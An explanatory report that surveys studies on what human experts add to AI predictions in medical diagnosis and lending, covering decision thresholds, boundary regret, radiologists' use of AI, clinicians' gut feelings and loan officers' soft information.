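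Alur, Laine and colleagues used this method to study the bleeding patients again in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024). Their decision trees had up to three questions in a row and gave seven groups. The doctors' decisions remained informative within groups that no such tree could divide further. But adding the decisions to the predictions reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136 on 724 new patients, which was not a significant improvement.

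The groups were more useful for dividing up the work. For each group, a hospital can admit every patient, discharge every patient or leave the decision to the doctor.

| Policy | Share of decisions automated | Admissions among patients with a bad outcome | Admissions among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide every case | 0% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Automatic admission for the highest-risk group | 7.6% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
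| Doctors decide in one group only | 86% | 97.4% | 53.6% |

Automatically admitting the highest-risk group changed nothing, because the doctors had admitted all of those patients anyway. The last policy avoids many needless admissions, but it admits fewer than the 99% of patients with a bad outcome that guidelines require. It may also do worse in practice, because the researchers compared all 2,187 possible policies on the same 724 patients, and some will look good by luck.

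In the chest X-ray study by Alur and colleagues, three radiologists and eight algorithms looked for atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, in 500 images. Overall, neither side was clearly better. But in a group of 148 patients for whom every algorithm predicted atelectasis, the radiologists' answers were more closely correlated with the truth than the algorithms' were. The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not, so each algorithm was correct for 106. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106, for a total of 107 correct answers. The other two radiologists had 97 and 107.

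The radiologists could tell some of these patients apart when the algorithms could not, but acting on their answers would have missed about one case for every patient cleared. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each mistake is. The answer counted as correct was the majority opinion of five other radiologists, which may favour human readers.

### Measuring what each side adds

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure information by how much better it could make a decision. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows from past data how each clue relates to the outcome and always picks the action with the best expected result. If *R* is the average payoff this person gets from a set of clues, the value that a human adds to a model is

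*R*(model's prediction and human's judgment) − *R*(model's prediction)

The value that a human adds to an AI model can differ greatly from the value that the model adds to the human. To estimate either value, researchers train one statistical model on information from both the human and the AI model and another on information from only one of them, use each to choose the best action, and compare the payoffs.

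Guo and colleagues applied this method to five image models and to the reports radiologists had written about the same chest X-rays. They used two blood tests for heart problems as the ground truth, which avoids judging radiologists by other radiologists' opinions. For every model, the reports and the model's output each contained information that the other lacked. But the analysis counted any improvement in the predicted probability as a gain, so it doesn't show that any patient would have been treated differently.

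The same measure can also show when people had information and did not use it. In a task where people judged whether videos were fake, the AI system's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's own judgments contained about 15%. When people could see the AI system's predictions, their final judgments contained about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions alone.

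Guo and colleagues also tested whether a model helps people more when it uses more information that they lack. They had 421 people estimate house prices before and after seeing a model's prediction. Some people saw a model whose inputs included two features that the researchers had made meaningless to humans, for example by labelling the year of renovation "Feature X". Others saw a model limited to the features people could understand. Both models were off by about 14% on average. The model with the extra information reduced people's errors only slightly more than the other, by 6.2 percentage points against 6.0. The gap was larger, 6.9 against 5.3, when the display highlighted the features that gave the model information people lacked.

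### Knowledge that changes no decision

Even perfectly reliable information is worthless for a decision if the best action stays the same. Suppose the hospital has to decide whether to admit each of the 1,000 patients overnight after the operation. Admitting someone who would not have bled costs 1 unit, sending home someone who then bleeds costs *m* units, and correct decisions cost nothing. For a patient with a risk of *p*, sending them home costs *p* × *m* on average and admitting them costs 1 − *p*. Admission is better when

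*p* > 1 / (1 + *m*)

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*. If a miss counts as 4 units of loss and a needless admission as 1, the threshold is 20%. The model gives every patient a 10% risk, so all 1,000 go home, and the 100 bleeds add up to 400 units. A doctor who knows which 50 patients take the blood thinner would admit them, because their risk is 60%. This prevents 30 misses but adds 20 needless admissions, so the total loss falls by 100 units to 300, before counting the cost of asking the patients.

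If a miss is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary admission, the threshold is 5%. The model's 10% risk estimate is above that, so the hospital admits everyone. A doctor who learns that 950 patients have a risk of only 7.4% would still admit them all, so the same knowledge has no benefit.

| Cost of a miss | Threshold | Model alone | With the doctor's knowledge | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | Nobody admitted, cost 50 | Nobody admitted, cost 50 | 0 |
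| 4 | 20% | Nobody admitted, cost 400 | The 50 admitted, cost 300 | 100 |
| 9 | 10% | Either choice, cost 900 | The 50 admitted, cost 650 | 250 |
| 11 | 8.3% | Everyone admitted, cost 900 | The 50 admitted, cost 790 | 110 |
| 19 | 5% | Everyone admitted, cost 900 | Everyone admitted, cost 900 | 0 |

The doctor has the same information in every row, and it improves the prediction by the same amount. Its *decision value*, the improvement in the outcome from acting differently, is greatest when the model's prediction equals the threshold. It is zero when the threshold is so high or so low that no answer from the doctor could move a patient's prediction across it.

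Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, turn this into a measure that they call *boundary regret*. Let *x* be what the model knows about a case, *h* what the human says, and *a* the action that looks best given *x* alone. Then

BR(*x*, *h*) = *V*(*x*, *h*) − *r*(*a*, *x*, *h*)

where *V*(*x*, *h*) is the expected reward of the best action given both *x* and *h*, and *r*(*a*, *x*, *h*) is the expected reward of sticking with *a*. Boundary regret is how much the hospital would lose by hearing the doctor out and then following the model anyway.

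When a miss carries a loss of 4, sending home a patient who takes the blood thinner leads to an average loss of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 units, and admitting them leads to an average loss of 0.4, so the boundary regret is 2. It is zero for the other 950 patients, because going home is still best for them. The average over all 1,000 patients is 0.1, or 100 units in total, which is the saving in the table. Shah and colleagues prove that in any decision with a fixed list of actions and fixed rewards, the value of consulting the human equals the average boundary regret. The result is a form of a classic theorem about the value of information, and they checked it with the proof software Lean.

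### Chest X-rays under three sets of costs

To see how much the rewards for correct answers matter with real experts, Shah and colleagues used a chest X-ray model and five radiologists who had each read the same 500 images for five conditions, giving 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. For each radiologist, they treated the majority vote of the other four as the truth. They then changed only the rewards. Finding a disease was worth the same as clearing a healthy patient in the first setting, five times as much in the second, and one fifth as much in the third.

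| | Equal rewards | Finding disease worth more | Clearing healthy patients worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | 50% | 17% | 83% |
| Combinations in which the radiologist ever had decision value | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Average correlation between better predictions and decision value | +0.48 | −0.05 | −0.11 |
| Strongest disagreements with no decision value | 11% | 28% | 97% |

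The last row covers the 10% of cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most, which a hospital might most want a radiologist to review. With equal rewards, the radiologist's opinion had decision value in nearly nine out of ten of these cases. With a threshold of 83%, it almost never did, because the model rarely gave a probability near 83% and a radiologist's opinion seldom moved it that far. The radiologists' answers were the same in all three settings, so they improved the model's predictions substantially in each.

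The difference matters when radiologists have time to review only some of the images. Shah and colleagues compared several ways of choosing 10% of cases for review, using only information available beforehand. The table gives the reward gained per 1,000 X-rays compared with no review.

| How to choose the cases | Equal rewards | Finding disease worth more | Clearing healthy patients worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
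| Highest expected boundary regret | 88 | 100 | 3 |
| Model's prediction closest to the threshold | 74 | 97 | 3 |
| Most new predictive information expected from the radiologist | 46 | 61 | 0 |
| At random | 39 | 53 | 1 |

Choosing the cases where a radiologist would add most to the prediction was only slightly better than choosing at random. Choosing cases with predictions near the threshold achieved most of the possible gain, and a hospital can do that without data on its radiologists. Estimating boundary regret helped further mainly when rewards were equal, because many predictions then lay near the threshold and it was useful to know which ones a radiologist was likely to change.

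These figures assume that the hospital combines the model's prediction and the radiologist's answer in the best way, so real gains would probably be smaller. Badly calibrated probabilities can also distort the estimates. In simulations where the true decision value was zero, multiplying or dividing the estimated odds by about 2.7 made 23% to 51% of cases appear valuable in some set-ups but had no effect in others.

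A hospital also has to decide how bad each error is before it can choose the right cases for radiologists to review. In a test where finding disease was worth five times as much, Shah and colleagues compared selecting X-rays based on those rewards with selecting them as if the rewards were equal. The two selections had no X-rays in common for review budgets of up to 20%. At 20%, assuming equal rewards reduced the total reward by about 7%, with the same model and radiologists.

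## What clinicians learn outside the medical record

In the study of patients with stomach or gut bleeding, the doctors' decisions reflected information missing from the nine features, but the data could not show where that information came from. Researchers have tested how much such information helps by giving radiologists a patient's history in some cases and withholding it in others. They have also recorded what doctors notice and ask when they meet patients.

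### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists diagnose past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system from chest X-rays. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. They always saw the X-ray, and the researchers varied two other kinds of information independently:

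| | Without clinical history | With clinical history |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI predictions | X-ray only | X-ray and history |
| With AI predictions | X-ray and AI | X-ray, history and AI |

The clinical history consisted of the patient's vital signs, laboratory results, and the treating doctor's notes on why the patient needed an X-ray. Such information can change what an image means. A cloudy patch in the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is the likely explanation, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

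The AI predictions came from CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the X-ray image to estimate each patient's probability of having various conditions. The main analysis covers two broad ones: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

Each radiologist worked both with and without each kind of information, so differences in skill could not distort the comparison. One group diagnosed every patient four times, once in each condition, with at least two weeks between readings so they would forget the earlier ones.

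Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists to estimate the probability of each one, and counted a condition as present if their average estimate was above 50%. A participant's error was the gap between the probability the participant gave and the correct answer, which was 1 if the condition was present and 0 if it was absent. The average error was 0.22.

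Clinical history reduced the radiologists' error by 4.0%, or about 0.01. AI predictions did not reduce it significantly, although the AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, they moved their estimates closer to them, shrinking the gap by 18.3%. They did not work faster with the AI, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

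The radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's predictions lacked. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best possible combination of the two would have an AUC of 0.88, higher than the AI's alone. Some of that gain may come from the radiologists reading the image differently and some from knowing the patient's history.

The benefit of clinical history was small, partly because some treating doctors' notes contain almost no information. The benefit may also be slightly overstated, because the five experts read the history too, so a radiologist who sees it may agree with them more often even when it misleads them all.

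The entire history was already digital, but CheXpert did not use it because such data are hard to obtain for training. Under US privacy law, somebody has to check written notes by hand for details that could identify a patient, so large collections of notes are much harder to build than large collections of images. A newer model that reads both text and images could use the history if a hospital gave it access.

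### Why the AI's predictions did not help

On average, the AI's predictions helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and harmed them when the AI was unsure. These effects cancelled out. People who combined information perfectly would not lose accuracy on average from an extra prediction, since they could always disregard it. To identify what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to the radiologists' estimates:

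log odds of final estimate = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log odds of own estimate

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Someone who combined the two sources perfectly would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would count only what the AI adds to their own reading as evidence. The radiologists differed from this ideal in two ways.

The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The estimate for *b* was 0.26, compared with 0.88 for *d*. This mistake alone would only have made the AI less useful, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the best estimate.

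The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. In an invented example, 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow and estimates a 50% chance, while the AI gives 30%. Because 30% is three times the usual rate, a radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence will raise the estimate to 79% if they give it full weight, or to 59% if they give it a weight of 0.26.

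But the AI's prediction reflects the same shadow, and the AI usually gives higher probabilities to images like this one, so its 30% is a reason to doubt that the patient has the condition. If 35% of patients with this pair of readings have the condition, the radiologist should have lowered the estimate from 50% to 35%. In the experiment, when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, although they would have lowered them if they had made the best use of the same information.

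Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how the radiologist's estimate would change if the AI's prediction were treated as independent evidence and given full weight.

| Effect on the estimate | Share of readings | Change in average error when radiologists saw the AI's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in the right direction, but not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
| Moves in the right direction, but too far | 52% | +0.032 |
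| Moves in the wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

In the example, giving the AI little weight limits the error from treating it as independent, so only telling radiologists to trust the AI more could make them less accurate in such cases. They would also need to know how the AI usually responds to images like the one they are reading.

Unless training can correct these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues recommend giving most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. They calculated the best way to divide cases when checking for cloudy areas in the lungs, assuming that a radiologist's time costs $10 per case. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost all cases. If a miss costs much more, radiologists should decide up to 51% of cases, mostly without the AI. The division with the fewest costly errors would save $4.90 per case compared with having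 radiologists decide every case, and would be more accurate.

The savings may be smaller in practice, because the calculation covers one condition at a time. If a radiologist must check the X-ray for a broken rib anyway, letting the AI decide about the lungs saves little. The advice also rests on averages, and 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI's predictions. But the advice has some support among specialists. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol called for a clear separation of roles between AI systems and radiologists in an editorial described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

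### Gut feelings about sick children

The radiologists in the experiment never met their patients. A family doctor who examines a feverish child also sees how the child moves and breathes, and hears what worries the parents. Sometimes the doctor feels that something is wrong but can't explain why.

Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (2012), tested whether a doctor's gut feeling contains information. They studied 3,890 children who saw a family doctor or community paediatrician in Flanders with a new illness. At the end of each consultation, before any test results arrived, the doctor recorded whether the illness seemed serious based on the child's history and examination and, separately, whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong.

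The doctors judged that 3,369 of the children were not seriously ill. Six of these children later went to hospital with a serious infection.

| Children judged not seriously ill | Serious infection | No serious infection | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor had a gut feeling | 2 | 44 | 4.3% |
| Doctor had no gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 | 0.1% |

The gut feeling was present in 2 of the 6 children with a serious infection (33%) and 44 of the 3,363 others (1.3%). A gut feeling therefore multiplied the odds of serious infection by 25.5, the ratio of the two shares (called the *likelihood ratio*). Few symptoms raise the odds that much. But with only six infections, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere between 7.9 and 82. Acting on every gut feeling would have meant 22 false alarms for each infection caught, which may be acceptable if the doctor responds by examining the child again or asking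 a colleague.

The feeling came partly from the parents. Doctors were far more likely to have it when parents thought the illness was unlike any the child had had before (odds ratio 36). Parents know how their child normally behaves when ill, which the doctor usually doesn't. A clinic could ask parents about this in a single question and record the answer.

A larger study in England had a less favourable result. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, followed 8,394 children with coughs and other symptoms of respiratory infection. Doctors and nurses had a gut feeling about 20% of them. Of these children, 1.8% went to hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the others (odds ratio 2.47). When the researchers adjusted for recorded facts, such as the child's age, wheezing and whether the skin drew in around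 the ribs with each breath, the odds ratio fell to 1.11, which was not statistically significant.

Like ExpertTest, this comparison checks whether a judgment still predicts the outcome among patients with similar recorded features. By that standard, the gut feeling mostly summarized signs that the clinicians had also written down. But those signs were in the data only because somebody had looked at the child and listened to their chest, so a model that received them might not need the gut feeling but would still depend on the examination.

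The two studies do not directly contradict each other. The English clinicians used the term more broadly, and they often had a gut feeling about children who were visibly ill. Among the 242 children they rated as only mildly ill despite a gut feeling, the feeling also did not predict hospital admission, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers did not record whether parents thought the illness was different from earlier ones, so they could not test the most interesting clue from Flanders. Treatment may also have hidden part of the effect, because 82% of the children who gave clinicians a gut feeling received antibiotics, compared with 26% of the others.

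In a hospital emergency department, gut feelings were again less informative. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, studied 162 feverish children in Riga, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. A doctor's gut feeling that something was wrong had a likelihood ratio of 3.1. Doctors had this feeling about 23 of the infected children, but 21 of those also had a recognised warning sign, such as drowsiness or fast breathing. The doctors' sense that a child would be fine was more useful. Of the 46 children they felt this way about, only 2 had a serious infection. Parents' belief that the illness was different had little diagnostic value here, with a likelihood ratio of 1.4, perhaps because most parents who take a child to an emergency department are already worried.

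Parents' worries may be more useful later, when staff ask about them repeatedly. Staff at a Melbourne hospital network asked parents or other caregivers whether they thought their child was getting worse, and recorded the answer alongside the vital signs. A study of this practice covered 73,845 emergency visits by children. Monash Health's *Trust the parents* reports that caregivers' concern was more strongly associated with admission to intensive care than any abnormal vital sign was. Monash University's *Research finds a parent's intuition for their child's health* makes the more cautious claim that concern was as strongly associated with serious illness as abnormal vital signs were. Only 24,239 of the visits had at least one recorded answer, according to HealthDay's *Caregiver concern can be key to identifying critical illness in hospitalized children* (2025). If staff were more likely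 to ask about certain children, the results may not apply to the rest.

### When a treatment does not fit the patient's life

A treatment can fail despite a correct diagnosis because of something about the patient's life. Suppose a patient's diabetes gets worse and the doctor prescribes more insulin. This is reasonable if the patient has been taking the insulin, but not if the patient stopped because it was too expensive. The physician Saul Weiner and colleagues call such mistakes *contextual errors*.

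Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver (*Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care*, 2010) measured how common these errors are by sending actors to doctors who did not know which patients were real. The actors played patients with common problems, and some scripts included a clue that the patient's circumstances mattered. Because the researchers wrote the scripts, they knew what a good plan had to include. Doctors made error-free plans in 73% of the simple visits, but in only 22% of those where circumstances mattered, and in 9% when the case also had a medical complication.

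In later studies, real patients carried audio recorders into their appointments at clinics for US military veterans. *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2013) covered doctors in specialist training, who had agreed to take part but did not know which visits patients were recording. *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) covered 666 clinicians at six medical centres.

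In both studies, trained listeners looked for signs, such as missed appointments or worsening blood sugar, that something in the patient's life might be interfering with care. They noted whether the doctor asked about it, whether a relevant circumstance emerged, and whether the doctor's plan took it into account. Months later, someone who did not know how the visit had gone checked whether the original problem had improved.

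| | 2013 study | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings reviewed | 601 | 4,496 |
| Warning signs | 548 | 6,860 |
| Warning signs the doctor asked about | 32% | 55% |
| Relevant circumstances that emerged | 208 | 2,985 |
| Circumstances the plan took into account | 59% | 71% |
| Problem improved if the plan took them into account | 71% | 73% |
| Problem improved if it did not | 46% | 46% |

Many of the warning signs were in the medical record, where a computer could find them, but the reasons for them usually weren't. One patient's blood sugar had risen, and from the record alone the patient would have seemed to need a stronger drug. The doctor asked and learned that somebody had twice stolen the patient's medication from the entrance to their apartment. The doctor had the medication sent to the clinic's pharmacy instead, and four months later the patient's blood sugar had fallen.

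Such errors also leave little evidence for a model to learn from. If a doctor never asks whether the patient can afford insulin, the notes will describe poorly controlled diabetes and a higher dose, which looks like good care. A model trained on many such records could learn that higher doses often fail in certain patients, but not that those patients weren't taking their insulin.

The improvement rates do not prove that adapting the plan caused the better outcomes. Doctors may find it easiest to adapt a plan when the problem has a simple solution, and such problems may also be more likely to go away by themselves. The 2020 study has some stronger evidence, because it also examined what happened after clinicians received feedback on their recordings. Clinicians went from taking 67% of circumstances into account to 72%, and their patients' rate of hospital admissions fell from 19.0% to 16.5%.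 That is a large fall for such a small change in planning, so something else may have contributed.

The best test so far is a randomised trial in Chicago, reported in *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022). Before 452 appointments, patients answered seven questions on topics such as difficulty taking medication, and software searched their records for warning signs. The doctor's screen displayed the results in 177 randomly chosen visits. In those visits, doctors took 57.7% of the relevant circumstances into account, compared with 50.1% in the others.

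However, the patients' problems did not improve more often. The rate was 42.6% when doctors had the information and 48.5% when they did not, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. The trial was probably too small to settle the question. Earlier studies suggest that adapting a plan raises the chance of improvement by about 25 percentage points. If so, adapting another 7.6% of plans would raise the overall rate by only about 2 points, which the trial could easily have missed. The trial does show that patients can provide some of this information digitally before they see a doctor, and that many doctors still don't use it.

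### Can an AI system ask the patient itself?

Unlike a fixed questionnaire, a language model can follow up on an unexpected answer. A question about why the patient's blood sugar had risen might have revealed the stolen medication. Doctors get many of these clues from conversation. *On paper it was a surgical success*, an interview study of specialist care, examined 25 cases in which doctors said they had adapted treatment to a patient's circumstances. In 72% of them, something the patient said alerted the doctor, most often resistance to a proposed treatment. Non-verbal cues played a part in 12%, though doctors may remember words better than gestures.

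How much information a model gets from a conversation depends on what people tell it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* tested this with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios. Participants had to identify the underlying condition and decide what to do about it. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or a source of their own choice. The models did well on their own, but participants who used them did not.

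The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect answers. A person has to decide which facts from the scenario to type, whereas a model working alone receives all of them. Someone without medical training may not know that a stiff neck matters more than a runny nose.

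A good doctor makes up for this by asking questions. The three models are old for late 2026, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out a written scenario rather than describing their own illness. Someone who is really in pain can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, but may also be frightened, confused or embarrassed.

Microsoft has tested whether its AI system, MAI-DxO, can choose the right questions. The system starts with little information about a case and has to ask for more or order tests before it makes a diagnosis. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, 21 British and American doctors correctly diagnosed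 19.9%, but they could not use search engines, textbooks or help from colleagues.

All of these doctors were generalists, who would normally look things up and refer many of the hardest cases to a specialist, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would do in ordinary practice. But the system's score shows that AI can often reach the right diagnosis in a difficult simulated case by choosing what to ask and which tests to order.

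Like an exam question, a simulated case contains only what somebody found out and wrote down. MAI-DxO can get a clear answer about a symptom in the case description. When asked, a real patient could also say that someone has stolen their medication, but if the description doesn't mention this, the simulation can only return no answer or a made-up one.

The doctors in the simulation can't see a patient wince or hear a parent insist that this fever is different. Like the comparison of doctors and AI on rare diseases, the simulation therefore measures differences in capability and leaves out most of the differences in information that a real consultation might create.

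In a test with real patients, an AI system could interview them before their appointments, and doctors could see the same patients without reading the interviews. Researchers could then compare which relevant facts each had found. Some patients might tell a computer about heavy drinking more readily than a doctor, and others might say less. The system would have time to ask about every missed appointment, whereas the doctors in the 2020 recordings asked about only 55% of the warning signs. But it could not feel a swollen abdomen, and it would need a camera or a microphone to notice how a child was breathing.

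## What loan officers learn outside the credit file

Like doctors, loan officers can learn things in conversation that are missing from the records. Suppose a baker asks a bank for a loan to buy a second oven, and the credit file shows two late payments last spring. A loan officer asks about them and learns that the baker's largest customer, a hotel, paid its bills late while it was changing owners. The officer also notices that the baker can give the cost of every loaf from memory, which suggests a well-run business. A model that uses only the credit file has a record of the late payments but not the reason for them.

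Lending is easier to study than medicine in one respect, because it is usually clear whether a borrower has repaid, and the lender records it. Some lenders have also randomly varied how much influence people have over a loan, so researchers can compare decisions about similar borrowers.

### Hard and soft information

Economists call the two late payments *hard information*, meaning facts that a bank can store as data and check. The impression of a well-run business is *soft information*, which is hard to reduce to numbers or pass on. The story about the hotel falls between the two, because the officer can write it down but the bank would need the hotel's payment records to check it. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives impressions of a borrower's integrity and the credibility of their story as further examples of soft information. It cites a 2019 review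 by Liberti and Petersen, which found that soft information matters most when past figures reveal little about a borrower, as with many small businesses.

Soft information tends to get lost when someone other than the officer who gathered it makes the decision. Suppose the officer gives the baker 4 out of 5 for competence and sends the form to head office. The manager there cannot tell what the 4 is based on, or whether another officer would have given a 3. An officer who earns a bonus for each approved loan could give every applicant a 4. A sensible manager will give the number little weight, and officers who realise this have less reason to visit applicants' businesses.

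The economist Jeremy Stein made a version of this argument in 2002. It implies that small banks have an advantage with soft information, because the person who meets the borrower can also approve the loan, while large banks do better with information that is easy to pass on. A model at head office is in the same position as the manager, since it receives only the 4.

Soft information could be especially useful when a credit file is *thin*, meaning it contains few past loans or payments. Suppose two applicants have never missed a monthly payment, but the first has made 120 payments and the second only 6. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the true rate of missed payments could be as high as 2.5% for the first and 39% for the second. A model can do little more than give the second applicant the average risk of people with similar files.

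Judging applicants by their average risk can shut out good borrowers. Suppose 100 applicants have identical thin files, 10 of them would default, and the bank lends only when the risk is below 8%. The bank rejects all 100 because their average risk is 10%. If a loan officer could use a short meeting to separate 50 applicants with a 4% risk from 50 with a 16% risk, the bank could lend to the safer half.

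Thin credit files are more common in some groups than in others. The economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found in 2021 that US credit scores were noisier predictors of repayment for historically underserved groups, mainly because those groups' credit files contained less useful information. A better formula for the same files could not fix that lack of information.

### A slider for trade creditors

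Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested whether lenders' own knowledge can improve on a credit model. The lenders were companies that offer trade credit, which means they sell goods to other businesses and let them pay later. They may know more about their customers than a bank would, because they deal with them often and see their orders. All 428 lenders used Credit2B, a service that combines payment records from many suppliers with other data. Its neural network scores each customer from 0 to 100, and the service recommends a credit limit.

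At the end of November 2018, a random half of the lenders got a slider on their screens. It started at the recommended limit, and they could move it up or down to reflect what they knew about the customer. The other half saw only the recommendation. Lenders in both groups could already depart from the recommendation within their employers' rules, and the amounts they lent differed from it by about 51% on average. After the slider appeared, this difference grew by about 18 percentage points more among lenders who had it than among those who didn't. Because both groups used discretion, the experiment tests the effect of giving people more of it rather than comparing people with a model.

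The lenders with the slider made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, and did not lend more in total. They moved credit towards customers with lower scores. Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more in their portfolios than in those of the other group. Their customers' scores from Experian, a separate credit bureau, also rose by 2 to 3 points more. The lenders had chosen the amounts before these changes, which suggests they knew something the model's scores did not reflect.

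Most of the benefit came from private companies with no accounts on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. For private companies that used social media, lenders with the slider did no better than lenders without it, although economists have traditionally regarded all private companies as opaque because they do not have to publish financial statements. Costello and colleagues think AI models can now get much of the relevant information about private companies on social media from newer kinds of data, leaving less for people to add.

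The lenders with the slider did worse than the others with customers who had many suppliers. They may have offered generous credit to win business, since their total orders grew by 68% more than the other group's. The order data do not show which customers placed the extra orders, so this explanation is uncertain. If it is right, the lenders accepted more late payments in exchange for sales, which would be a mistake by the standard of a model trained only to predict late payments.

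Two months is a short time to judge a loan portfolio. Costello and colleagues also did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare, which makes chance findings more likely. As a check, they used a method that searches the data for the groups of customers with whom lenders departed most from the model. It also picked out private companies with little or no social media presence, but these are not necessarily the customers with whom lenders did best.

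### People and a formula in car lending

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) directly compared people with a model. In 2013, one of the ten largest US car lenders introduced an automated system and began randomly assigning each loan application to it or to a human underwriter, who assesses the risk and sets the terms. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans.

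The automated loans earned a profit of about 29.1% of the amount lent, compared with 26.4% for the underwriters' loans. The automated loans' interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher, and their default rate was 1.6 points lower. Most loans had not reached the end of their term, so these profits partly depend on forecasts. But among the nearly 19,000 loans with data for their full term, the system's profit advantage was almost the same, at 2.5 points.

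The winning system was very simple. As Jansen and colleagues explain, it put the borrower's risk factors into a regression equation. The underwriters used guidelines to sort borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rates.

The underwriters' incentives were part of the problem. Several lenders can bid for the same loan, so underwriters have a reason to offer low rates to win it. This lender required a higher rate and a special exception for risky borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. The underwriters approved many risky loans just below that limit, at low rates. In that range, automated loans were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years than the underwriters' loans, and the system's profit advantage grew to 7.5 points.

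The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that underwriters did about as well as the system on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones, where one might expect people to be most useful.

The underwriters, however, had little opportunity to collect soft information. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, explains that in 90% of US car loans the dealer works with the customer and sends the application to lenders electronically. An underwriter may contact the dealer about missing or inconsistent data but relies mainly on the file. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well people and a formula use recorded facts than of the value of unrecorded ones.

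### Officers who revise an AI system's recommendations

Chen and colleagues studied a lender whose officers do talk to borrowers. The company is based in Zhejiang, China, and lends to small businesses. Loan officers made its lending decisions until 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer cover high risks by charging more, and it wanted to lend to a wider range of businesses.

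The AI system analyses over 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application to an officer at random. The officer meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, then makes the final decision and writes down the reasons. Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI system had recommended rejecting 61% of them.

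| Average per loan | AI recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Estimated profit | 12,109 yuan | 13,153 yuan |

On average, the officers added profit worth 0.2% of the amount lent, but they reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans. To find out when they helped, Chen and colleagues used a language model to sort the officers' comments by topic, and also looked for signs of bad incentives, distrust of the AI system and tiredness. The table shows how much higher or lower the officers' added profit was when each factor was present.

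| Factor | Share of loans | Difference in added profit, as % of amount lent |
|---|---|---|
| Comment about support from the borrower's family | 13% | +0.46 |
| Comment explaining a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +0.44 |
| Long comment | 25% | +0.37 |
| Comment about the business's prospects | 14% | +0.22 |
| Comment about a referral by a client or acquaintance | 34% | +0.22 |
| Borrower also has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.47 |
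| Officer and borrower come from the same place | 5% | −1.00 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in approving loans | 41% | −0.70 |
| Application comes from a remote area | 13% | −0.60 |
| Officer asked for data the AI system had already used | 18% | −0.48 |
| Approval on a working day near a holiday | 5% | −0.38 |
| Approval during the busiest hours | 26% | −0.23 |

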